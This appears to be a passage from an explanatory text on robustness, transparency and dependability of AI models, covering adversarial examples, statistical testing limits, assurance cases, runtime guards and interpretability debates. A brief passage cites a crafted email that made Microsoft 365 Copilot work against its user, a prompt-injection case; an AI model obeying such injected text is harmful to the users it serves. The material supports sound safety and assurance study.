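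The definition with ε fits photographs better than text. If every pixel changes slightly, a person sees the same picture, so the model's answer should stay the same. Text has no comparable distance within which changes are safe. Deleting "not" from "do not refund this customer" reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Testers of agents therefore tend to define the range as a list of rewordings, faults or attacks, and the result depends on who wrote the list.

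Evidence of robustness also comes in two strengths, of which testing is the weaker. A tester who finds a harmful change has shown that the safe distance is no larger than that change, but one who finds nothing may have searched badly. For example, someone who tried 20 random changes of length up to 0.45 on the loan applicant would have about a 64% chance of seeing no refusal, even though some changes in that range cause one. A proof, which researchers call certified robustness, covers every change up to a stated size. The calculation that gave 2/5 is such a proof. For neural networks, Tibo and colleagues call it infeasible to determine the exact distance at each test input, and like most researchers they use the distance to the nearest adversarial example found as an estimate. This estimate can be larger than the true safe distance but never smaller.

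A proof of robustness is still limited by its assumptions. For example, a proof may show that no tiny change to an image's pixels can make a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. That proof does not cover snow, because snow changes many pixels by a lot.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

A developer would save a great deal of work if a model that resisted attacks also tended to cope with new surroundings. Corso and colleagues looked for links of this kind in more than 500 image classifiers, of which they trained 287 themselves. The classifiers did one of three jobs: naming 182 species of animal in photographs from automatic cameras, sorting satellite images by land use, or finding breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. The researchers scored each one on five measures:

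- accuracy on images like those in training
- accuracy kept under distribution shift, such as a new camera site or hospital
- accuracy kept under four automated attacks, which could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range
- calibration
- ability to flag images unlike anything the model should handle, such as a satellite photograph given to the cancer detector

Both robustness scores are ratios. A model that recognises 80% of animals at familiar cameras and 60% at new ones scores 0.75 for robustness to distribution shift, while a model that recognises 40% at both scores 1. The ratio separates robustness from accuracy, as Tibo and colleagues recommend, so a buyer needs to see the model's accuracy as well.

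Corso and colleagues found that the five measures were largely independent. For most pairs, the R² was below 0.2, so a straight-line relationship with one measure accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. But models that withstood distribution shift also tended to be better calibrated on all three jobs, and more accurate models were slightly worse at resisting attacks. A model's robustness to one distribution shift only weakly predicted its robustness to another.

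Their explanation is that training leaves a large network underspecified. Many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well but can differ in properties that the developer did not measure. Choosing the most accurate model therefore leaves its resistance to attack largely to chance.

Improving one property can still affect another. Before calculating the correlations, the researchers grouped the models by technique and subtracted each group's average. The correlations therefore describe differences among models built in similar ways and don't measure the effects of the techniques themselves, some of which improved several properties. Combining up to five models improved every measure except the flagging of unfamiliar images, and raised the average of the five scores by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training was the only technique that substantially and consistently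 improved resistance to attack, but on the wildlife photographs it reduced both accuracy and robustness to new sites.

Temperature scaling comes closest to an improvement without a downside. After training, the developer divides all the model's raw scores by one number, chosen to make the resulting probabilities more realistic. The highest score stays highest, so the model gives the same answers, but its confidence usually becomes more accurate. Corso and colleagues found no strong effect on how well models resist attacks or flag unfamiliar images.

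The study covers image classifiers from 2023 and earlier and doesn't set a pass mark. The researchers note that the acceptable failure rate depends on the use. In aviation, for example, it can be as low as one in a billion per hour, while doctors accept far more risk when the alternative is also dangerous. They did not include interpretability, so the low correlations are not evidence about how robustness relates to transparency.

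### Transparent about what, and to whom

People who call a system transparent may mean that they can understand its mechanism, trace a single decision, or know how its developers made it. The lender's engineer needs to understand the mechanism, while a refused applicant wants to know about one decision. A regulator may want to know which past loans the developers used as examples, and whose loans they left out.

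Transparency also depends on the observer. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't then know everything relevant about it. It is "essentially" opaque if their nature prevents them from ever knowing all of it. Greif stresses that people differ both in what they know and in what they count as relevant. The formula 3a − 4b is clear only to people who know a little algebra. Even a mathematician who could follow every step would miss something important if nobody had said that a was income and b was debt.

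In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel divides transparency more finely, into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, with particular data on a particular machine. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others.

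In one of Creel's cases, cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. They understood the model but not everything the code was doing. In another case, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes. An engineer could study both the algorithm and the code and find nothing wrong, because the fault exists only in the run where the bit flipped.

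It is hard to say whether neural networks are transparent because they involve two algorithms, the training procedure and the one the network learns from it. Engineers know the training procedure well. Given all the weights, they could also trace a small network's calculations neuron by neuron, but Creel points out that they still might not know why it classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel therefore concludes that such a network lacks functional transparency.

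### Measuring transparency

The best-known standard for transparency of the mechanism is simulatability. Lipton (2016) suggests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people fully understand a model only if they can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. Whether they can do so depends on the model's size as well as its type. Lipton argues that no kind of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions) may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

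Researchers can test simulatability directly. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured how often people correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Other questions asked how the formula would behave as one variable moved within a given range. These were meant to capture what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have its own meaning. Scores from such a survey depend on the respondents as well as the formula, so accountants would probably score higher than children on the same formula.

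It is easier to limit the model's size and assume that people will be able to follow it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Depth is only a rough guide to whether a person can simulate a tree. A tree that is ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, though any one applicant answers just ten. One decision may therefore be easy to trace even if nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Creel similarly objects to Lipton's standard because following one path through a program does not amount to understanding the program.

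To assess transparency about a single decision, researchers look at explanations and how faithful they are to the model's actual calculation, which is a separate and difficult problem. To assess transparency about a model's development, they mostly count disclosures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and elsewhere maintain, scores AI companies against 100 indicators of what they make public, such as where their training data came from. A company could score highly on such an index even if no one, including its own staff, understood how its model works.

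The reverse gap is common among models with "open weights", whose parameters anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examines came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Someone who downloads one of these models can inspect every parameter but cannot check what the model learned from. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code, which shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

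Even someone with full access to a system may not understand it. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. For example, someone who opens a file of billions of parameters can see all of them but interpret almost none.

### The same function in two forms

The loan model shows why robustness and transparency differ in kind. The lender could replace the formula with a small neural network that computes four intermediate values:

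- p = max(0, 7a − b)
- q = max(0, b − 7a)
- r = max(0, 4a + 3b)
- s = max(0, −4a − 3b)

The expression max(0, …) keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero, as the units in many real networks do. The network's score is p − q − r + s. For the applicant at (2, 1), p, q, r and s are 13, 0, 11 and 0, so the score is 2, as before.

The match holds for every a and b, because p − q always equals 7a − b and r − s always equals 4a + 3b. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 3a − 4b. An engineer could do the same with 500 pairs of units and random-looking weights, chosen so that the total is still 3a − 4b. That network would contain 3,000 numbers, none of which would need to be 3 or −4.

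All three versions approve and refuse exactly the same people. In each, the nearest refusal to the applicant at (2, 1) is 0.4 away, because that distance depends only on which inputs get which outputs. An attack on the applicant's figures that works on one version therefore works on all of them. Yet a loan officer could check the formula in a few seconds but could not make sense of the 3,000 numbers. A mathematician with the right software might simplify the big network back to the formula, so the network would be much less opaque to that person. Robustness to changes in the input depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, while transparency depends on the form the system takes and on who is observing it.

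Equally readable models can also differ greatly in robustness. The formula 30a − 58b gives the applicant the same score of 2 and takes no more arithmetic than 3a − 4b. But the decision now flips at a distance of about 0.03 instead of 0.4, and an error of about £230 in each figure can reverse it. This comparison holds only for applicants near that point, and others may be safer under the new formula. A simple rule can also be fragile for every applicant. If the lender approved anyone whose income in whole pounds was an even number, the rule would be easy to apply, but a £1 change in income would reverse any decision.

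### Four real systems

Real systems occupy all four combinations, as long as we state the change and the observer.

The electronics on some balloon-borne telescopes are both robust and transparent. Creel describes "space-qualified" circuits that resist the bit flips caused by cosmic rays and can detect and repair those that occur. Engineers designed the repair mechanism, so people who have the design can follow how it works. Both properties are easier to achieve here because the mechanism is not a learned model.

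Credit scores are fairly transparent but not robust to borrowers who try to raise them. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors as the lender's formula does, and gave interpretability as a reason. Some factors are easy to manipulate. For example, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and keeping their spending the same, although they are no better able to repay. The formula still works as designed, but the score becomes a less reliable measure of creditworthiness. The score is also more transparent to FICO's staff, who can read the weights, than to borrowers, who know mainly which factors count.

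Large pre-trained image models can be robust without being transparent. They learn from a large, general collection of images before developers train them for a particular task. In tests by Corso and colleagues, such models kept substantially more of their accuracy when recognising animals at new camera sites, but the researchers say the reasons are still unclear. The same kind of model had low resistance to attack on the cancer images, so "robust" here refers only to performance in new surroundings.

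Before the EchoLeak patch, Microsoft 365 Copilot was neither robust nor transparent. A crafted email could make it work against its user's interests, and its language model contained no readable rule that an engineer could inspect to see how it would treat such an email.

### Objections to the contrast

Robustness is also relative, but we call only transparency a relation because it depends on who is asking. Once the lender has fixed the decision, the kind of error, its size and the tolerance, the answer about robustness is the same for the engineer, the applicant and the regulator, even if some of them do not know it. The answer about transparency can still differ between them, even when the system and the question are fully specified.

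A more serious difficulty is that some kinds of robustness do depend on a system's form. Tocchetti and colleagues report that a general definition of robustness in machine learning concerns errors in a model's parameters, not its inputs. By that definition, the formula and the four-unit network are not equally robust. If a memory fault lowers the 7 in p = max(0, 7a − b) by 15%, p falls from 13 to 10.9, the score falls to −0.1, and the applicant at (2, 1) loses the loan. A 15% error in either of the formula's weights leaves the score at 1.1 or more. The contrast between robustness and transparency therefore holds for changes to the input, which include adversarial examples, snow and reworded instructions, but not for errors in the parameters. It also needs qualifying for average robustness, which depends on the inputs a model usually receives as well as on its function.

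Another objection is that an observer who can send a system unlimited queries could learn its whole function without looking inside, so systems that compute the same function would seem to be equally transparent. An observer who sees the loan model's scores and already knows that it is a weighted sum needs only two queries, because (1, 0) returns the first weight, 3, and (0, 1) returns the second, −4.

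Without that knowledge, querying is much weaker. Suppose a programmer has added a hidden exception that refuses anyone with an income of exactly £31,416 and debts of exactly £2,718. If both figures can be any whole number of pounds below a million, there are a trillion combinations, and an observer testing a thousand a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Someone who could read the code would probably find the exception in minutes.

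The objection is still partly right. Finding out what a system does is one part of transparency, and an observer with unlimited queries could learn this equally well for the formula and the network. They would still not know how either one works or how its developers made it. Knowing how a model works matters when the lender wants to change it. To make debts count for less, an engineer with the formula replaces the 4 with a 3, while an engineer with the network has to work out which of its 3,000 numbers to change. The example also supports the contrast between transparency and robustness, because each extra query makes the model more transparent to the observer without changing its robustness.

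Finally, an opaque model can get a worse robustness certificate than a transparent one, because proofs of robustness work on a model's internals. One common method follows the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the calculation. Suppose income and debts may each move by up to 0.2. In the formula, 3a is at least 5.4 and 4b is at most 4.8, so the score is at least 0.6 and the method proves that the loan is safe. In the four-unit network, p is at least 11.4 and r is at most 12.4, so the method shows only that the score is above −1. The proof fails because the method combines the lowest p, which requires a low income, with the highest r, which requires a high one, and these cannot occur together. For the network, the method can certify changes of up to about 0.13 in each figure, less than half the true limit of 0.29.

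Tibo and colleagues anticipate this problem by insisting that robustness must not depend on the tools people use to assess it. By that rule, the network and the formula are equally robust, and the applicant is equally safe with either. But a bank examiner who had only the network and this method of proof would have to treat the network as the riskier model.

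## Whether a system can be shown to be dependable without being understood

An examiner who does not understand a model's internals can still run it many times and count its failures. How rare the failures have to be mostly determines whether this count alone can show that the model is dependable.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the airline wants to show that its customer-service agent mishandles fewer than one request in a million. Call that limit p. An agent with a failure rate of exactly p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass them all. The airline wants (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

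To show that the agent's failure rate is below one in a million, the airline needs 3 million trials. If the agent passes them all, the airline can make this claim with 95% confidence, because an agent that failed more often than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so. If the agent fails once, the airline needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials without a failure | Time at 10,000 requests a day |
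|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 7 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 820 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the program failed at exactly that rate, testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

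Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of a further t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a one in eleven chance of running another 10,000.

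Trials of a software agent are cheaper than test flights. Butler and Finelli's figures show that the number of trials matters more than the hours of testing. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if testers could try a new input every tenth of a second. If each trial of the airline's agent cost 10p, 3 million trials would cost £300,000, which a large company could afford, but 3 billion would cost £300 million.

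Someone also has to judge every result. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results had become more important. The wrong answers in τ-bench's key are one example of this problem. If the judge approves one kind of mistaken refund every time, 3 million trials won't reveal it. Contrary to what others had supposed, Littlewood and Strigini said they hadn't set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

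### Where the count stops being valid

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the agent will receive. If testers write 3,000 requests and reword each one a thousand times, they have 3 million trials. But if the agent handles every version of a request alike, those trials provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, enough to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 requests. Requests from an ordinary week are also a poor sample of what customers will ask when a storm closes an airport.

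Random trials, even in large numbers, are also weak evidence of how a system will respond to attacks. An odd phrase might make the agent refund any amount, yet appear in only one of every ten billion ordinary requests. A test of 3 million such requests would have about a 0.03% chance of including the phrase, but a thief who discovered it could put it in every message.

The airline must restart its count of trials whenever the supplier replaces the model. If that happens every 90 days, the airline has time for 900,000 trials of each model at its usual rate, enough to support a claimed failure rate of about one in 300,000. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so the airline would struggle to argue that the old model's record should count for the new one.

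Repairs cause the same difficulty, because engineers can gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini, who make this point, add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Later repairs also bring smaller gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

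### What understanding adds

Airliners fly with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) explains how engineers justify this. They list the ways the system could cause harm and write requirements that prevent or limit each one. They then check that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program satisfies the specification, and that any code not tied to a requirement does no harm. The result is a structured argument called an assurance case.

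An assurance case gives engineers a prior opinion, which Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer lacked. Suppose they are 95% confident that the program contains no faults. Then the chance that it will run without failure is at least 95%, however long the period. Testing addresses the remaining 5% of doubt. By a method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, n hours of testing without failure then support an expectation of about 10n more failure-free hours. Ten thousand hours of testing, which is feasible, can therefore cover the 100,000 hours that a small first fleet might fly in a year. That year's experience supports the next year's flights by a larger fleet. Early passengers face a somewhat higher estimated risk, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable because the evidence at each stage is strong enough for the flying that follows.

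This reasoning does not hold for a learned model, because engineers have no complete specification to check it against and cannot explain why its parameters should produce the right behaviour on inputs outside the training data. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but think it falls well short of the understanding that assurance needs. A more basic difficulty with most language models is that users have already seen them fail, so nobody can start out 95% confident that they contain no faults.

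Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance of about one failure in 1,000 as weak, one in a million as modest and one in a billion as strong. They accept that properly designed statistical testing could be enough for some uses that pose no immediate threat to life, but they think the usual benchmarks for AI systems do not meet that statistical standard.

### Guards around an opaque model

If engineers cannot rule out faults in the model, they can try to stop those faults from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the options with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A fault moves the system from OK to error, and fault avoidance prevents this. Fault tolerance returns the system from error to OK before it fails. If that doesn't work, failure management brings it to a safe failure, as when a faulty train halts and staff take it out of service. After an unsafe failure,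 such as a crash, resilience means restoring the service, perhaps with changes to the signalling.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for machine learning, so they rely on fault tolerance, using "guards" that check the model's behaviour while it runs and step in when necessary. They call this the "dependability" perspective. In the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers try to make the model itself good enough through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the labels are partly arbitrary, since dependability engineers treat the two words as synonyms. Real designs fall on a spectrum, according to how much of the safety argument depends on the model.

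The approach works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and conventional guidance takes over if it starts to leave. The safety argument then requires a very good understanding of these conventional systems, but none of the model that normally flies the drone.

The airline could do something similar with a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund larger than the fare paid. But that code could not check whether a customer's account of a bereavement was true, or whether the agent had described the refund policy correctly. Checking either would require interpreting language, so the guard would probably need a language model of its own.

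Self-driving cars have the same problem with perception. A conventional program can check that a planned manoeuvre will not hit anything, but only if it has the position of everything around the car, and that information usually comes from machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never worked out her path. A guard that relied on the same information could have approved the car's course. Bloomfield and Rushby add that making perception more robust would not be enough, because a guard needs perception to be accurate as well as stable.

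A guard without machine learning, such as a simple radar that triggers the brakes, is easier to verify but cruder. It may brake for harmless objects, and it doesn't prevent many other kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layered systems, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down in an emergency. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, and the other two keep disruptive shutdowns rare.

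A car's main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A separate AI safety system that detected only an unidentified obstacle could change lanes before the simple emergency system braked hard.

Layering systems adds less safety than their individual failure rates suggest because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some cases are hard for every system. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Suppose instead that 1% of cases are hard, and that each system fails independently on 1% of those and on no others. Each still fails once in 10,000 cases overall, but they fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often.

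A supporter of the trustworthiness perspective can reply that guards protect only against dangers that somebody has listed. A general-purpose assistant has too many uses for any such list to be complete, so the model itself must provide much of the assistant's safety. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this, and say that guards for general-purpose systems give less assurance. Their best answer is that designers can often change the system's task to suit the guard. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians.

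### Judging reliability from outside

Some philosophers think engineers ask for too much understanding. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that even when a computer simulation has too many steps for any person to check, scientists can still be justified in believing its results if it is a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good one tomorrow more likely, while a good espresso from an unreliable machine was luck.

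They call their view computational reliabilism and name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

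Robustness here is a property of a finding, not of a single system. In one example, researchers simulated an epidemic in Italy with two models, one of individual people and one of populations linked by travel, and compared the results.

Goldman's original theory doesn't require people to show that their reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this when anyone questions a source of evidence, so a scientist who relies on a verification method must be able to defend it. They admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends.

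Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types: technical performance, connection to established science, and scrutiny by the relevant communities. High accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just memorisation. Durán argues that the result does not justify calling anyone a criminal, because the network has no connection to what researchers know about crime.

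Durán also uses the case to argue against transparency, claiming that it would be circular to justify the network's output by pointing to the inner workings that produced it. This argument is less convincing, because someone who learned that the network used only measurements of the face would have an excellent reason to distrust it. Durán acknowledges that a defender of explanations could make a similar reply.

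The evidence that Durán prefers also depends on some transparency. Durán considers BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for treating COVID-19, more reliable because its developers built in established knowledge about genes, drugs and diseases. Outsiders can count this as evidence of reliability only if the developers disclose it. Under computational reliabilism, people therefore don't need to follow each calculation, but they still need to know how the developers built and tested the system.

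An engineer's main objection is that none of this evidence supports a numerical estimate of dependability. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a record of past successes justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%, and 98 give only 99%. Durán also offers no way to weigh one kind of evidence against another, and accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not elsewhere. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

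The best reply is that a system that works most of the time is dependable enough for many purposes. Scientists who used BenevolentAI did not give baricitinib to patients based on its output alone. Other researchers warned that the drug might leave some patients vulnerable to other infections, the developers accepted limits on its use, and laboratory testing continued. A wrong suggestion at the first stage would have wasted time and money, but later checks could have caught it.

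### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Doctors often have to use treatments that they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They have also relied on plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

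People who put accuracy ahead of interpretability conclude that hospitals should test a diagnostic model carefully and use it if it performs best, even if nobody can explain its answers. They argue that patients are harmed if a simpler model misses more cancers. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice".

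The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that patients usually face this choice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful categories, such as age or number of past convictions. COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. A long form also leaves more room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

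Rudin also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, so in such cases interpretability improves accuracy.

Rudin objects to adding an explanation to an opaque model afterwards. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it in place of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also argues that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless absolutely necessary, and that it is unclear that such models are ever necessary.

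A well-known pneumonia model shows what each side gets right. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction fitted the records because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. With a readable model, a doctor could notice the odd rule about asthma and correct it. A supporter of accuracy can answer that the hospital should have tested whether patients did better when doctors used the model to decide on admission, rather than whether its predictions matched the records, and that this requires a trial.

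The comparison with aspirin has limits too. A tablet has the same chemistry every year, while a supplier can change a model overnight. Clinical trials also usually measure benefits and harms in percentages, not in failures per million. The strongest argument on the accuracy side is that this precision may be enough when the alternative is a doctor who also makes mistakes. Rudin's best point is that many developers never try to build an interpretable model, so they don't know whether using one would reduce accuracy. The answer could also depend on the task, since Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data, and Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved the interpretation of images.

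An opaque model's greater accuracy helps only if doctors use the model. According to the abstract of *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If an opaque model is right 95% of the time but doctors follow it in only a third of cases, they will be right about 85% of the time. If an interpretable model is right 90% of the time and they follow it in four-fifths of cases, they will be right 88% of the time. The opaque model would do better if doctors came to trust it, or if clear explanations persuaded them to follow the interpretable model's wrong advice.

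### Part of dependability, or evidence for it

Some of the disagreement is over what "dependable" means. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) requires any claim of dependability to be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A claim should therefore also specify whether dependability includes transparency.

In slides for IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of dependability researchers, Karthik Pattabiraman includes transparency in the definition of dependability. By that definition, an opaque system with a perfect record is not fully dependable, and no amount of testing could change this. If the lender replaced its 3,000-number network with the formula 3a − 4b, its system would become more dependable, even though all its decisions, including the mistakes, would stay the same. The definition helps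 buyers who want disclosure, because they don't have to prove that disclosure prevents failures. But it also lets a supplier present better documentation as a gain in dependability when failures are as common as before.

If dependability means only that failures are acceptably rare and mild, transparency provides evidence about it. The network and the formula are then equally dependable, but the lender has better grounds for its claims about the formula. Other evidence can replace transparency if it is strong enough. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure may be enough to show that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. Transparency can also provide evidence against dependability, because a readable model may turn out to contain an obvious fault.

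Avižienis and colleagues keep the older definition of dependability, which is based on justified trust. This definition falls between the two because it makes evidence part of dependability but does not require that evidence to come from transparency.

Even with an agreed definition, the airline would not know how much evidence it needs. Durán's scientist wants a result that is probably right and that others will check, while Bloomfield and Rushby's aircraft engineer wants a failure rate too low for any feasible test to confirm. Both can be right. The harder cases lie between them, at around one failure in a million. A company can run enough trials to confirm that rate, but a model update or a determined attacker can invalidate the results. In these cases, a simple guard or some knowledge of the model's workings can add evidence that more trials would not provide.

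Treating transparency as evidence also leaves out some of the reasons people want it. A prisoner kept in jail partly because of a model's output may want to know why, even if the model is almost never wrong. On this definition, the prisoner is asking for fairness or accountability, which a system could fail to provide while meeting every standard of dependability.

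## How training for robustness changes a model's explanations

Developers use adversarial training to keep a model's answers stable under attack. The training also changes the pictures people use to explain those answers, although its objective doesn't include explanations. The simplest such picture is a saliency map, which displays the input gradient as an image. A pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the model's score a lot. An ordinary image classifier's map usually looks like static, while an adversarially trained classifier's map is often mostly dark, with bright pixels along the outline of the object.

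### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Take a photograph with loss L, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the entries of its input gradient, one for each pixel. If an attacker changes the pixels by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the loss rises by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. Suppose the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. The most damaging choice is to brighten by ε each pixel whose entry is positive and darken by ε each pixel whose entry is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the loss after the attack is approximately

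L + ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

Adversarial training minimises the loss after the attack, which is, to a first approximation, the ordinary loss plus a penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

An attacker might instead be limited to moving the whole photograph a straight-line (Euclidean) distance of at most ε. The most damaging direction is then along the gradient, and the penalty is ε times the gradient's length, √(g₁² + g₂² + …). In both cases, the gradient's size is the largest rise in loss, to first order, that a change of size 1 can cause. Mathematicians call this measure of size the dual norm of the norm that limits the attacker. For the loan formula 3a − 4b, the gradient's size is 7 if each figure has its own limit and 5 under a straight-line limit.

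*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the penalty for any limit of this kind. It also shows that training on equal shares of original and attacked photographs halves the penalty's weight, to ε/2. A developer can therefore skip the search for attacks and add the penalty directly to the loss, a method called gradient regularisation. In 1991, long before researchers worried about adversarial examples, Drucker and LeCun proposed the version that uses the gradient's length, because they expected less sensitive models to do better on new data.

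The derivation treats the loss as a straight line near each photograph, which is accurate only when ε is small. The approximation worked well in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, where a network's vulnerability closely followed the average size of its gradients. Gradient regularisation also gave some protection against attacks that take many small steps. But the gradients on training photographs differed strikingly from those on test photographs, and the researchers concluded that a network's gradient properties do not carry over well to new data. The penalty may therefore have less effect on the maps of new photographs, which are usually the ones people want explained.

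The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of the score for the class the model chose. With two classes and a single score, one gradient is a multiple of the other, so both give the same pattern, but the gradients are less closely related when there are more classes.

### How the attacker's limit shapes the map

Imagine photographs with only two pixels. A stop sign is brighter than a speed limit sign by 0.2 in the first pixel and by 0.1 in the second, and the model's score has to be 1 higher for the stop sign. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient (g₁, g₂) must satisfy 0.2g₁ + 0.1g₂ = 1. Many gradients do, including these three:

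| Gradient | Sum of entries | Straight-line length | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 4.47 | 4 |
| (3.33, 3.33) | 6.67 | 4.71 | 3.33 |

All three models separate the two signs equally well. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the model with gradient (5, 0) is the safest, because its entries have the smallest sum of any gradient that meets the condition. If the limit is on the straight-line length of the change, (4, 2) is the safest, because it is the shortest. If the attacker has a total of ε to divide among the pixels, (3.33, 3.33) is the safest. That attacker would put all of ε into the most sensitive pixel, so the penalty depends on the gradient's largest entry.

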